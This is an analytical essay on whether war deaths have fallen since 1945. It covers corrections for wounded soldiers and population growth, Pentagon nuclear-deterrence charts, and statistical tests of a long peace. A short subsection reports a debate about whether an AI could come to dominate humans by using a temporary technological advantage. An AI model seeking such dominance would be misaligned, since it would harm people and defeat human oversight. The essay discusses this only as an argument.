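Fazal calculates that battle deaths have fallen by about 50 per cent since 1946, but that the fall is under 20 per cent if the wounded are included. She doubts that such a small decline amounts to a trend. Her percentages imply that casualties per death rose by a factor of about 1.6, as they would if the number of wounded for each person killed rose from 3 to a little over 5. That is plausible for the world as a whole. But battle deaths per head fell by 92 per cent between 1950 and 2025, and the same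 correction reduces that fall only to 87 per cent.

The next table repeats the comparison for other ratios. It assumes three wounded per death in 1950, which gives 92 casualties per 100,000 people that year.

| Wounded per death in 2025 | Casualties per 100,000 in 2025 | 1950 rate divided by 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 21 | 4 |
| 17 | 34 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the casualty rate falls by almost two-thirds even if every fighter had the best American care of the 2000s. Few fighters get care anything like that. Fazal (2014), in *The Reports of War's Demise Have Been Somewhat Exaggerated*, concedes that rich countries have gained most from medical advances, while most wars are civil wars in poor ones. She notes that even in poor countries, vaccination programmes and aid organisations have improved the odds of survival.

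The war in Ukraine suggests that the effect can vanish. The Washington Examiner's *Unrelenting war in Ukraine sees skyrocketing death toll in fifth year* reports estimates from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that, as of July 2026, Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties, including 400,000 to 450,000 dead, and Ukraine 525,000 to 625,000, including 125,000 to 150,000 dead. That is just over 2 wounded or missing per death for Russia and about 3 for Ukraine, no better than the old ratio. Drone attacks on ambulances and stretcher parties are probably part of the reason.

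Ukraine accounted for 62 per cent of battle deaths in 2025. If we use its actual ratio of about 2.5 wounded per death and assume 6 for all other wars, the casualty rate was 9 per 100,000 people, a tenth of the 1950 rate. Medicine therefore explains only a small part of the fall between 1950 and 2025. It may explain more for years without a war like Ukraine's, but Mogensen quotes Fazal's conclusion that total casualties "still fell" once she counted the wounded.

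The wounded-to-killed ratio misses soldiers' deaths from disease, which Correlates of War counts. Vaccines and clean water account for some of the difference between older wars and recent ones.

### The divisor

World population was about 2.5 billion in 1950 and 7.5 billion in 2017. If wars had killed 100,000 people in each of those years, the death rate would have fallen from 4 to 1.3 per 100,000 solely because the population grew.

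Between 1950 and 2025, battle deaths fell from about 575,000 to 153,600, a factor of 3.7, while world population grew by a factor of 3.3. Together, these changes produced the twelvefold fall in the rate, with population growth accounting for nearly half of it in proportional terms. Whether deaths are divided by population also affects statistical tests. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) found a likely decline from 1947 only after dividing by world population.

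#### Do bigger populations fight proportionally bigger wars?

A falling rate of war deaths need not mean that people have become more peaceful if war deaths normally grow more slowly than population. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt made this argument in a 2017 study. According to *Modern civilization doesn't diminish violence* (2017), a news release on the study, they compared 24 societies without a state, 19 countries that fought in the First World War, 22 that fought in the Second, and 11 chimpanzee communities. In all of these groups, larger populations had a smaller share of their members killed each year.

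In a passage quoted in Vridar's *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (2019), Falk and Hildebolt report that the number of chimpanzees killed each year was unrelated to the size of their community. If a community of 50 and a community of 150 each lose one member a year to equally violent neighbours, the larger community has a third of the death rate of the smaller. Falk and Hildebolt concluded that small human societies were more vulnerable than states, not more violent.

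(Scientific American's *Steven Pinker* describes the same study as finding that absolute deaths rise faster than population. If the share killed falls as population grows, deaths must rise more slowly than population, so both statements can't hold for the same comparison.)

Oka and colleagues put numbers on the relationship with a power law:

> war deaths = a constant × population^Z

If the exponent Z is 1, deaths grow in proportion to population and the share killed stays the same. If Z is below 1, the share falls as population grows. Oka and colleagues estimated exponents for army size in the same way.

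| Relationship | Exponent | 95% interval | Effect of doubling the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army size, villages and states together | 0.86 | 0.78–0.93 | Army 1.8 times as large |
| Army size, states since 1816 | 0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | Army 1.97 times as large |
| Deaths, First World War | 0.62 | 0.14–1.15 | 1.5 times as many deaths |
| Deaths, Second World War | 0.89 | 0.65–1.12 | 1.9 times as many deaths |
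| Deaths, both World Wars | 0.82 | 0.61–1.03 | 1.8 times as many deaths |

Researchers found no link between deaths and population in the smaller wars fought by the United States and Britain. Losses in such wars depend on how many troops a government sends, and a government can send 10,000 soldiers whether its country has 50 million people or 300 million.

This is weaker support for the scaling argument than it first seems. The exponent of 0.86 comes from fitting one line to both villages of a few hundred people and modern states. Among states alone, armies grow almost exactly in proportion to population. Deaths in the World Wars may have too, since the intervals for their exponents all include 1. Oka and colleagues also found that deaths rise faster than the size of the forces involved, with an exponent of 1.18. Multiplying that by 0.86 gives 1.01, which would make deaths roughly proportional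 to population, although the two exponents come from different sets of data.

Scaling could explain only part of the fall since 1950. With an exponent of 0.82, the 3.3-fold increase in population would have lowered the death rate from 23 to about 19. With the lowest exponent in the table, 0.62, the rate would have fallen to about 15, and if deaths did not depend on population at all, as in the smaller wars, it would have fallen to 7. The actual rate in 2025 was 1.9.

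Armies can also shrink relative to population for reasons unrelated to scaling. Van Weezel cites research showing that military mobilisation rose from 1859, when railways could move and supply huge armies, and declined from about 1970 as guided missiles replaced massed troops. Smaller armies have fewer soldiers to lose, so military deaths can fall even if governments are no less willing to go to war.

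#### Dividing by the countries at war

Braumoeller preferred to divide by the population of the countries at war. People in Brazil were not at risk in the Korean War, so counting them makes the war look milder than it was for those involved. This divisor can reverse a comparison between wars. The Korean War killed about ten times as large a share of the world's population in an average year as the war in Ukraine did in 2025.

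The annual death rate for the Korean War is 42 per 100,000 when measured against the combined population of the two Koreas, China and the United States, about 735 million people. The 2025 rate for Russia and Ukraine is about 50 per 100,000, based on their pre-war populations.

His divisor, the population of the countries at war, has its own problems. It makes the Korean War look mild because it includes China's 550 million people, most of whom were nowhere near the fighting. If a populous ally joined a war with a single brigade, the death rate would drop immediately. The rate also doesn't reflect wars that never start. If governments began half as many wars but fought each one as fiercely as before, it would not change, even though nuclear deterrence is supposed to work by preventing wars.

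*Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online course on the study of war, compares four measures for wars between states from 1816 to 2014. Total deaths per war show no trend, but deaths per head of world population, per head of population in the countries at war, and per soldier in their armies all decline. Growth in the civilian population can't explain the fall per soldier. However, according to the chapter, medicine, new weapons and changing norms could each produce such a decline, and Braumoeller's statistical test found no good evidence of a decline on any measure he used.

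#### Pinker's defence of the world rate

Pinker defends dividing deaths by world population in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). His simplest reason is that the rate measures individual risk. He also argues that a larger population contains more potential killers, so if violent deaths stay level while population triples, something must have changed to let the additional people live in peace.

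The argument about individual risk is sound. The argument about potential killers works well for murder, which anyone can commit, but governments start wars, and population growth doesn't create governments. To measure how often states go to war, it is better to divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight each other, as Braumoeller does.

War deaths have also fallen far since the World Wars in absolute numbers. About 2.4 million soldiers a year died in the Second World War, more than 15 times the number of battle deaths in 2025. The decline since 1950 is much smaller and depends on the years compared. The toll in 2022 was almost half that of 1950. But the toll in 2025 was about two and a half times that of a typical year in the late 1950s, although battle deaths were nearly the same share of world population in both periods.

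The corrections for medicine and population can be combined by counting the total number of people killed or wounded. Assuming three wounded per death, about 2.3 million people were killed or wounded in battle in 1950. Using the ratios above for Ukraine and for other wars, the number for 2025 is about 740,000. The number of casualties therefore fell about threefold, compared with a twelvefold fall in the death rate.

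## Is the nuclear era less deadly than the centuries before 1914?

The World Wars were so deadly that a death rate well below theirs could still be ordinary by the standards of earlier centuries. Since the 1990s, American defence officials and nuclear strategists have argued that war since 1945 has killed a smaller share of humanity than in any other period since 1600. They have often relied on versions of a single bar chart.

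The chart exaggerates the difference because its bars cover periods of very different lengths. In the best-known version, the share of humanity killed from 1946 to 1999 is 65 to 77 per cent lower than in each of the three centuries before 1900. Converting the same figures to annual rates reduces the gap to between 36 and 58 per cent.

### The "G.I. Joe" chart

An unidentified member of the American defence community drew the earliest known version of the chart by hand, using death figures from Sivard's reports and population figures from the 1994 *World Almanac*. It was circulating by the mid-1990s, according to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* (Scouras, 2019). Its nickname comes from a cartoon above the bar for the Second World War, which shows Joe, an infantryman whom Bill Mauldin drew for an army newspaper. The chart gives war deaths as a percentage of world population: 2 per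 cent for the seventeenth century, 1.85 per cent for the eighteenth and 0.1 per cent for the last period, which ends in 1990.

US Strategic Command, which commands the country's nuclear forces, produced a computer-drawn version of the chart for a 1998 report on nuclear policy. In *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era*, Ice, Scouras and Toton conclude that Strategic Command copied the old chart without recalculating it. The periods and percentages are the same, except that 1.85 is rounded to 1.9. The new chart's title has "fatalities" where the hand-drawn chart had "casualties", a word that normally includes the wounded. The last bar covers ten more years, to 2000, but still stands at 0.1 per cent, although nobody in 1998 could have known how many people would die in the last two of those years.

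Admiral Richard Mies, who led Strategic Command from 1998 to 2002, brought the chart to a wider audience. He used it to support his case in *US Nuclear Threat Can Enhance Stability*, a 2006 interview with Slakey and Ouellette for APS News, the American Physical Society's newspaper. Two months later a reader, Loren Booda, objected in a piece there titled *Thinking Outside the Bomb-Box* that some of the variation might come from better statistics. That can't explain the fall, since better statistics should have raised the recent counts. Booda also suggested that the ups and downs might be erratic and show no trend, which is harder to dismiss.

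Mies published the chart again in 2012 and 2013, and Keith Payne and the former defence secretary James Schlesinger included a version in a 2014 study. The later versions have two extra bars, one between the World Wars and one after 1945. These bars cover years and deaths that the neighbouring bars had included, so the neighbouring bars should have become shorter, but apparently nobody adjusted them.

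In March 2013, Mike Rogers, a Republican congressman from Alabama, handed out Mies's version of the chart at a House hearing on nuclear deterrence. *Exchange of the Day* (2013), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reproduces part of the transcript. Rogers said that war had killed about 2 per cent of the world's population from 1600 to 1800 and about 1 per cent after that. After the World Wars and "with the advent of nuclear weapons", he said, the figure had dropped to less than a tenth of 1 per cent. He asked the witnesses whether this wasn't "hard objective, quantifiable data" that nuclear weapons have a chilling effect on war. Bruce Blair, a co-founder of the disarmament group Global Zero, replied that it was "just a correlation" and that, by the same logic, every country should have nuclear weapons.

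Rogers's last number, 0.1 per cent of the world's population, is too low if it covers all the years since 1945. In the middle of that period, 0.1 per cent was about 4.4 million people. PRIO counts about 5.8 million battle deaths in just the five deadliest wars between 1946 and 2002.

The following January, Air Force Magazine's *Is “Zero” Really a Great Idea?* (2014) used Mies's chart to argue against President Obama's goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The caption describes the world before nuclear weapons as "awash in the blood of conventional conflict".

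### The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review

The most prominent claim that the nuclear era is less deadly is in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy. The *Review* says that "periodic and catastrophic wars among Great Powers were the norm" for centuries before nuclear deterrence, and that the absence of such wars since then "has coincided with a dramatic and sustained reduction" in how many people war kills. "Coincided" doesn't mean that nuclear weapons caused the reduction. But the accompanying chart divides history since 1600 into a "conventional era" and a "nuclear era", and on the next page the *Review* credits American nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a return to frequent great-power war.

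Pentagon historians supplied new data for this chart, so its percentages differ from those in the G.I. Joe chart. The bars for the three centuries from 1600 to 1900 are between 1.15 and 1.75 per cent. The figure is 1.12 per cent for the First World War and 2.27 per cent for the Second, and the bar for 1946–1999 is labelled 0.4.

That last bar is labelled 0.4 per cent, but Ice and colleagues put its height at between 0.25 and 0.3 per cent and could not tell whether the label or the drawing was wrong. The historians had divided deaths by the average of world population at the start and end of each period, which for 1946–1999 is about 4.2 billion. A share of 0.4 per cent is about 17 million deaths, while the bar as drawn represents 10 to 13 million. PRIO's total for battle deaths alone is in the same range as the lower figure. The historians' main source, Brecke's catalog, is meant to include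 deaths from hunger and disease as well, so the label is more plausible than the drawing, and even the label may be too low.

The chart also doesn't support the statement about the *number* of lives lost, because it shows shares of world population. By the Pentagon's method, the nineteenth century had an average population of about 1.3 billion, so a bar of 1.15 to 1.75 per cent represents 15 to 23 million deaths, or 150,000 to 230,000 a year. The 17 million deaths from 1946 to 1999 come to about 315,000 a year. On the Pentagon's own figures, more people died in war in an average year of the nuclear era than in an average year of the nineteenth century, and the number fell only in comparison with the World Wars.

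Another figure on the same page is wrong. The page gives a reasonable total of 80 to 100 million deaths in the two World Wars, but then gives an average of "over 30,000 fatalities per day". The wars lasted about 3,760 days (July 1914 to November 1918 and September 1939 to September 1945), so the average was 21,000 to 27,000 a day. An average of 30,000 would require 113 million deaths.

The authors may have used a daily figure for the Second World War alone. White's 66 million deaths, divided by that war's roughly 2,190 days, come to about 30,000 a day. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, put the figure at about 33,000, according to Air University's *Stratcom chief deterrence keeps major power conflicts off world stage*. He added that the 58,000 American troops lost in Vietnam would equal two days of the Second World War. This compares one army's losses in Vietnam with the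 deaths of all countries in the Second World War, including civilians. At Hyten's rate, PRIO's 2.1 million battle deaths for Vietnam would equal about nine weeks.

Some critics objected more to what the chart leaves out. In POGO's *Gambling On History*, Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association said a full picture of the risk would include the likely deaths in a nuclear war.

### Why the long bars are taller

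Each bar is a cumulative share: all the deaths in a period divided by one population figure. If population and the annual death rate stay constant, its height depends on the length of the period:

> height of the bar in per cent = annual deaths per 100,000 people × number of years ÷ 1,000

Suppose war kills 20 of every 100,000 people every year for centuries. A bar covering a hundred years would reach 2 per cent, and a bar covering five years only 0.1 per cent. On a chart with a few century-long bars followed by a five-year one, war would seem to have almost disappeared, though the annual death rate had not changed. The US government's statistics handbook, which Ice and colleagues quote, describes a histogram as a chart with equal-sized intervals.

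Dividing each bar in the 2018 chart by the number of years it covers removes this effect. The table is based on the assumption that the bar for the First World War covers five calendar years and the bar for the Second World War covers seven.

| Bar in the 2018 chart | Years | Height | Per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the three centuries, 1600–1900 | 100 | 1.15% | 12 |
| Middle one | 100 | 1.31% | 13 |
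| Highest | 100 | 1.75% | 18 |
| First World War | 5 | 1.12% | 220 |
| Second World War | 7 | 2.27% | 320 |
| 1946–1999, as labelled | 54 | 0.4% | 7 |
| 1946–1999, as drawn | 54 | 0.25–0.3% | 5–6 |

According to the labels, the bars for the three centuries are about three to four times as high as the bar for 1946–1999, but their annual death rates are only 1.6 to 2.4 times as high. The bars understate how deadly the World Wars were by comparison. The First World War has a shorter bar than any of the three centuries, although its annual death rate was more than twelve times as high as theirs.

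Ice and colleagues warn against another misreading of the long bars. The G.I. Joe chart's 2 per cent for the seventeenth century compares war deaths with the population at one date, which is much smaller than the number of people who lived during the century, so it doesn't mean that war killed one in fifty of them. Roughly 550 million people were alive in 1650. With about 20 million births a year, some 2.5 billion people would have lived through at least part of the century. Eleven million war deaths would be 2 per cent of the 1650 population but only about 0.4 per cent of everyone who lived during the century.

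In the Pentagon's numbers, the rate for 1946–1999 is still the lowest in the table after correcting for the unequal intervals, even with the higher of the two figures for that period. The numbers therefore don't fully support Ice and colleagues' claim that the nuclear era's apparent advantage over all earlier periods is an artefact of those intervals. The intervals explain much of the gap, and whether the rest is real depends on whether the percentages are right.

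### Trying to reproduce the charts

Ice and colleagues checked the G.I. Joe chart by adding up the deaths in Sivard's tables for each period and dividing them by the almanac's mid-period population figure. Their results were fairly close to the chart's after 1900 but very different for the earlier centuries, and reasonable changes of method did not remove the mismatch. The bars of nearly 2 per cent for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries were the chart's main evidence that the distant past was deadlier than the nuclear era, and nobody has been able to show where they came from.

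Ice and colleagues asked the Pentagon's historical office what sources it had used for the 2018 chart. The office replied that it had used Brecke's catalog, "with some additional verification" from Sivard's 1996 report. It was unclear what this verification involved, so the researchers calculated the percentages from each source separately. Brecke's catalog gave results close to the chart's for the first three centuries. But for the twentieth century, the chart's percentages were much lower than those from either source.

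This mistake affects the comparison with earlier centuries. If the correct share for 1946–1999 were a hypothetical 0.6 per cent instead of 0.4, the annual rate would be 11 per 100,000, almost the same as in the least deadly of the three centuries. The Pentagon's sources therefore support a smaller gap than its chart shows.

Scouras also criticised the historians for combining incompatible databases and for how they divided deaths by world population. The population problem is minor for the nuclear era, since using the population in the early 1970s, the middle of the period, would raise the last bar by only about a tenth.

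### The year-by-year series

Ice and colleagues then calculated a rate for every year from 1600 to the late 1990s, once from Brecke's catalog and once from Sivard's tables. With one-year intervals, every bar covers the same length of time, and the population at one date is close to the number of people who lived during the interval. They spread the deaths from multi-year wars evenly across the years and interpolated linearly between population estimates.

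Yearly war death rates since 1945 are low compared with the first half of the twentieth century. But they are similar to the rates in long stretches before the First World War, and slightly higher than some of them. Ice and colleagues conclude from the plotted series, not from a statistical test, that the low rates of the nuclear era are not unprecedented.

The Pentagon compared whole centuries, including their worst wars, with a period that begins just after the deadliest war on record. This kind of comparison can make an ordinary quiet period look new. A century with 30 years of heavy war at 40 deaths per 100,000 and 70 quieter years at 5 would average 15.5, about the same as the century bars in the 2018 chart, yet most of its years would be as peaceful as the nuclear era. Scouras points out that quiet periods typically follow major wars. It would be fairer to compare the years since 1945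 with the decades after earlier great wars, and by that standard the death rate since 1945 doesn't stand out.

This is a good answer to the claim that nothing like the nuclear era had happened since 1600, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that the nuclear era has been less deadly than the average of earlier centuries.

### Missing wars and missing years

The old data probably make earlier centuries look more peaceful than they were. Ice and colleagues note that the databases have few conflicts before 1800 outside Europe, North America and Asia, and they expect older wars to be missing from parts of the world with poor records. If adding the missing wars raised the death tolls by a fifth, in line with Brecke's guess about the gaps in his catalog, the rates for the three centuries would rise from 12–18 per 100,000 to 14–21. The missing wars were probably smaller than average, though,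 so the increase may be less than a fifth.

The new series also stops in the 1990s, before the least deadly years of the nuclear era, so it gives too much weight to Korea and Vietnam. The rate of battle deaths was about 0.2 per 100,000 in 2005 and averaged roughly 1 from 2000 to 2025. Adding these 26 years to the Pentagon's 0.4 per cent lowers the average since 1946 from 7 to about 5 per 100,000. This overstates the improvement somewhat, because the recent figures leave out indirect deaths.

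Other databases show a clearer break, but most don't go back far enough. Lacina and colleagues found a decline in data that begin in 1900, so their main comparison is with the World Wars. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* uses Project Mars, which covers conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and reports that such wars began much less often after 1950. The evidence for a decline remains strong for wars with more than the median number of soldiers killed in action, and it becomes stronger when those deaths are divided by world population.

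This is some of the best evidence that the second half of the twentieth century differed from the nineteenth. Two huge wars can dominate an average death rate, but they add only two to a count of wars. The comparison is still limited because the earlier period runs to 1950, so it mixes the century before 1914 with the World Wars and the years around them. A database of conventional wars also leaves out much of the guerrilla fighting and killing of civilians that made up a large part of the violence after 1945.

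### White's figures by century

A table on Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, avoids the problem of unequal intervals by giving an average annual rate for every century. Karnofsky calculated the rates from White's list of the hundred deadliest events, which includes slave trades, famines and other atrocities as well as wars. The last column below excludes the non-war events among each century's three largest.

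| Century | All events, per 100,000 a year | Wars among the three largest events (share of deaths) | Other events among the three largest (share of deaths) | Rate without those other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 104.9 | Ming collapse in China (48%), Thirty Years War (14%) | Atlantic slave trade (9%) | 95 |
| 18th | 33.3 | Conquest of the Americas (14%) | Indian famines under British rule (34%), Atlantic slave trade (17%) | 16 |
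| 19th | 44.6 | Taiping Rebellion in China (36%) | Indian famines under British rule (16%), Congo Free State (11%) | 33 |
| 20th | 81.1 | Second World War (33%) | Mao (20%), Stalin (10%) | 57 |

The seventeenth century has a far higher rate here than in the Pentagon's chart, where no century exceeds 18 per 100,000. The fall of the Ming, a series of rebellions and invasions that ended a Chinese dynasty, alone accounts for about 50 per 100,000 a year when averaged over the century. Brecke's catalog must count far fewer deaths for the fall of the Ming, since its results are close to the Pentagon's. This is the clearest example of how much the count for a single war outside Europe can change the comparison.

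White's figure for the Ming collapse may be much too high, however, because it comes from census records, which also shrink when a weakened government loses track of its taxpayers. White had the same problem with the An Lushan rebellion, an eighth-century Chinese war. The records show 36 million people missing, but he eventually counted 13 million deaths for his ranking. Without the Ming collapse, the seventeenth century's rate for wars drops from 95 to about 45.

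Karnofsky sees no clear trend from the thirteenth century to the twentieth, because one or two enormous events determine the rate for each of the worst centuries, but he notes that the death rate since the middle of the twentieth century has been much lower. Whether it is much lower depends on which deaths one counts and which year one starts from. If one includes deaths under Mao, in the Soviet famine and in Cambodia, the average from 1946 to 1980 is about 43 per 100,000 a year, nearly the same as White's 44.6 for the nineteenth century. Even if nobody had died in war or atrocities from 1981 to 2000, the average for 1946–2000 would still be 27, not far below the eighteenth century's 33.

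White's data give only an upper limit on the rate of war deaths after 1945. Excluding the two World Wars and the victims of Mao and Stalin, his data include about 55 million deaths in the twentieth century. Roughly 8 million of these came from Russia's civil war and the famine that followed. If all the others had died after 1945, the rate for the rest of the century would have been about 21 per 100,000 people a year. The real rate was lower, because some of these people died in wars between 1900 and 1945 or in killings outside war. The nuclear era's rate was therefore well below those of the seventeenth century (95) and the nineteenth (33), but it could have been above or below that of the eighteenth (16).

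## Could the fall since 1945 be chance?

The two World Wars caused around 60 per cent of the twentieth century's war deaths, and no war as large as either has happened since. Such wars may have become less likely after 1945, or the world may have been lucky for eighty years.

Statisticians have tested this repeatedly and still disagree. Their results give fairly good evidence that middle-sized wars, which kill several thousand soldiers, have become rarer since about 1950. The evidence is even stronger for wars that are large relative to world population. But the record is too short to show that another World War has become less likely.

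### How war sizes are distributed

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker pacifist, studied wars that took place between 1820 and 1945. He found that their sizes had a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which a few very large events account for most of the total. More exactly, they followed a *power law*:

> probability that a war kills x people ∝ x^−α, for every x above some minimum

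The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get bigger, so a lower exponent means more giant wars. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) gives Richardson's exponent as about 1.5 for events with more than 1,000 dead and about 2.4 for smaller ones, down to single murders.

Clauset repeated the analysis with modern methods on the 95 wars between states that Correlates of War lists from 1823 to 2003. He estimated an exponent of 1.53 for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. For wars above that minimum, this implies:

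> share of wars with at least x deaths = (x ÷ 7,061)^−0.53

A war ten times as large is therefore only 3.4 times as rare.

| Battle deaths, at least | Share of wars above the minimum | One war in |
|---|---|---|
| 70,610 | 30% | 3.4 |
| 706,100 | 8.7% | 11 |
| 7.1 million | 2.6% | 39 |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 1.6% | 61 |

Most familiar quantities don't behave like this. Clauset imagines Americans whose heights follow a power law but still average 1.7 metres. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them one by one would record long runs of tiny people before a giant greatly raised the average.

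If the exponent is below 2, the formula gives an infinite average war size. As more wars are observed, the average never settles, because sooner or later a bigger war pulls it up. Real wars can't kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite, but a few decades of data give a poor estimate of it.

As a simplified example, suppose a new war starts every two years, and each has a 1 in 95 chance of killing 16.6 million people and otherwise kills 50,000. The long-run average is about 224,000 deaths per war. But 73 per cent of sixty-year periods have no giant war and average 50,000 deaths per war, while those with one giant war average about 600,000. A historian comparing the two kinds of period would see a twelvefold difference, although the risk of war was always the same.

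Richardson also claimed that wars start at random and at a constant rate, which statisticians call a *Poisson process*. The chance of a new war is then the same every year, however long ago the last one began. In Clauset's data, the gap between new wars averages 1.91 years and is never longer than 18. The power law and the constant rate together give a *stationary model*, in which the chance and the size distribution of wars do not change over time. Most of the tests check whether the years since 1945 are too peaceful to fit this model.

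Richardson was undecided. He wrote that the variations "might be merely random", but he also saw "a suggestion, but not a conclusive proof" that mankind had become less warlike since 1829 (quoted in Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel, *After the Hemoclysm*). The number of wars had fallen slightly, while his theory implied it should have grown with population.

### Tests that find no change

The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk analyst Nassim Taleb studied the longest period. Mogensen describes their dataset as 565 conflicts over two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb applied extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large events. They measured the gaps between large wars, allowed for errors in the historical death tolls, and found no trend. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences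 of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that simple averages of past years underestimate the risk, because most short periods miss the giant war, as in the example above.

Other researchers can't check this result because the data are unpublished. The test is also badly suited to finding a change in 1945. Mogensen quotes an objection from the economists Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel, who imagine a coin that lands heads half the time for 500 flips and 30 per cent of the time for the next 65. All 565 flips would give about 270 heads on average, compared with 282 for a fair coin, and that difference is well within the range of chance. The last 65 flips would give about 20 heads, compared with 32 for a fair coin, and a fair coin would produce so few only about once in a thousand tries. Cirillo and Taleb never compared the years before and after 1945 in this way.

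Clauset made that comparison by counting how often large wars began. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars begun | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars began half as often after 1939 as before. To test whether this could be chance, Clauset simulated alternative histories that kept the real starting years of the 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. In these histories, a war is as likely to be large after 1939 as before, yet 62 per cent of them contain a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11 per cent contain a period as violent as 1914–1939.

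Clauset's figure of 62 per cent is the chance that such a calm period occurs somewhere in the 181 years, not specifically between 1940 and 2003. If the 24 large wars were scattered at random over the whole record, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 years is about 10 per cent. Clauset's figure is fairer if people chose 1940 as the starting point only because the years after it looked calm. But nuclear weapons give a reason to expect a change in the 1940s regardless of the death tolls, so 10 per cent is closer to the relevant number for the nuclear argument. That is still above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

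Clauset also estimates a 43 per cent chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. One of the 95 wars was that large, and about 52 new wars begin in a century. If each has a 1-in-95 chance of being that large, the chance that none is will be (94/95)^52, or 58 per cent, which leaves 42 per cent for at least one. The 1-in-95 figure is based on a single war, so it doesn't rule out a true rate forty times lower or five times higher.

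Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, estimated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as evidence against chance. In the later study, he extended the simulations beyond 2003, assuming that large wars continued to begin every 12.8 years, and again found that it would take about a century. Having no large wars after 2003 would have shortened that time by only a few decades, and the war in Ukraine has since ruled out that scenario. He told Nautilus, in *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, that a model that included who fights whom, where and why might reduce the time needed.

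Braumoeller reached a similar result in *Only the Dead* (2019), which compared wars up to and including the Second World War with later ones. According to *Is War Less Deadly?*, he used a test that works even if war sizes have no finite average, and found no good evidence of a decline in either total deaths or deaths relative to population. He warned that a war deadlier than the World Wars is "not at all unlikely" within his readers' lifetimes. That warning depends on extending the power law far beyond the size of any war since 1945.

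#### A dispute about AI

Heavy tails make it equally hard to show that war is getting worse. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok used Our World in Data's curve of the death rate since 1400 to argue that new technology rarely shifts the balance between attack and defence for long, and that an AI was therefore less likely to come to dominate humans by inventing new technology. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that death rates don't measure that balance and that a temporary advantage could be enough for an AI to take over. He also argued that the peaks of the curve had been rising since 1600. A commenter objected that a slight rise in the worst cases can't establish a trend when death rates are heavy-tailed. O'Keefe replied that this had moved him significantly away from his claim about the peaks. The same objection weakens Tabarrok's argument, because a curve this erratic could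 also hide a real trend.

### Tests that find a change

An older calculation suggests that the great powers were unlikely to have fought so few wars by chance. Pinker, whom Mogensen quotes, used the frequency of wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945 as his baseline. He put the chance of 65 years with only one such war, in Korea, at one in a thousand. With a baseline that starts in 1815, he put the chance of at most four wars involving a great power below 0.4 per cent.

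Nuclear deterrence is supposed to prevent these wars, so the result matters more for the nuclear argument than a count of all wars. But a baseline from 1495 mixes very different centuries. Spagat and colleagues note that the historian Azar Gat found two long periods of great-power peace in the nineteenth century, so the rate may have fallen well before 1945. The count also depends on definitions. Clauset notes that researchers disagree about when China became a major power and whether the Korean War was a war between major powers.

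#### Searching for the date

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used almost the same data as Clauset, the 95 wars between states in Correlates of War, but reached a different conclusion. They looked for the year in which the distribution of war sizes most probably changed, rather than fixing a date in advance, and the best candidate was 1950. They modelled wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, which gave them more data and let them detect a change among middle-sized wars. An earlier version of their work also pointed to 1965, so the date is approximate.

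Fagan and colleagues allowed for any number of changes in the distribution of war sizes. Their method divides the list of wars into periods, scores how well a separate distribution fits each period, and subtracts a penalty for each additional break. Without the penalty, the best fit would put a break between almost every pair of consecutive wars.

They first tried various versions of the method on artificial data, made up of 600 power-law events whose exponent changed once, halfway through. Most versions got even the number of changes wrong. The most successful version could not detect more than one change, so they chose another that had also done comparatively well. It found breaks in the real data at around 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and around 1994, whether or not deaths were divided by world population. The journal version, *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*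 (2020), gives broad periods instead of exact years, which suits the uncertainty better.

The method detects any change in the distribution, not only declines, and the break around 1910 marks the start of the deadliest period in the record. The break around 1950 also looks less exceptional as one of four in two centuries. If the distribution has changed every few decades, a stationary model is wrong, and so is the assumption that the calm since 1950 will last.

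#### Fixed dates and population

Spagat and van Weezel tested two dates, 1945 and 1950. They preferred a list of wars by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, which includes many wars missing from Correlates of War, including civil wars. They divided each war's death toll by world population. Of the 574 wars on the list, 362 began by 1945 and 212 began later.

Their test starts from the first 362 wars, only one of which was as large as the Second World War. If the odds stayed the same, each later war had a 1 in 362 chance of being that large, and the chance that none of the 212 later wars would be is (361/362)^212, or 56 per cent. For wars at least as large as the First World War, of which there were two, the chance is 31 per cent. For wars at least as large as the American Civil War, the third largest, it is 17 per cent, which is still too high to rule out luck.

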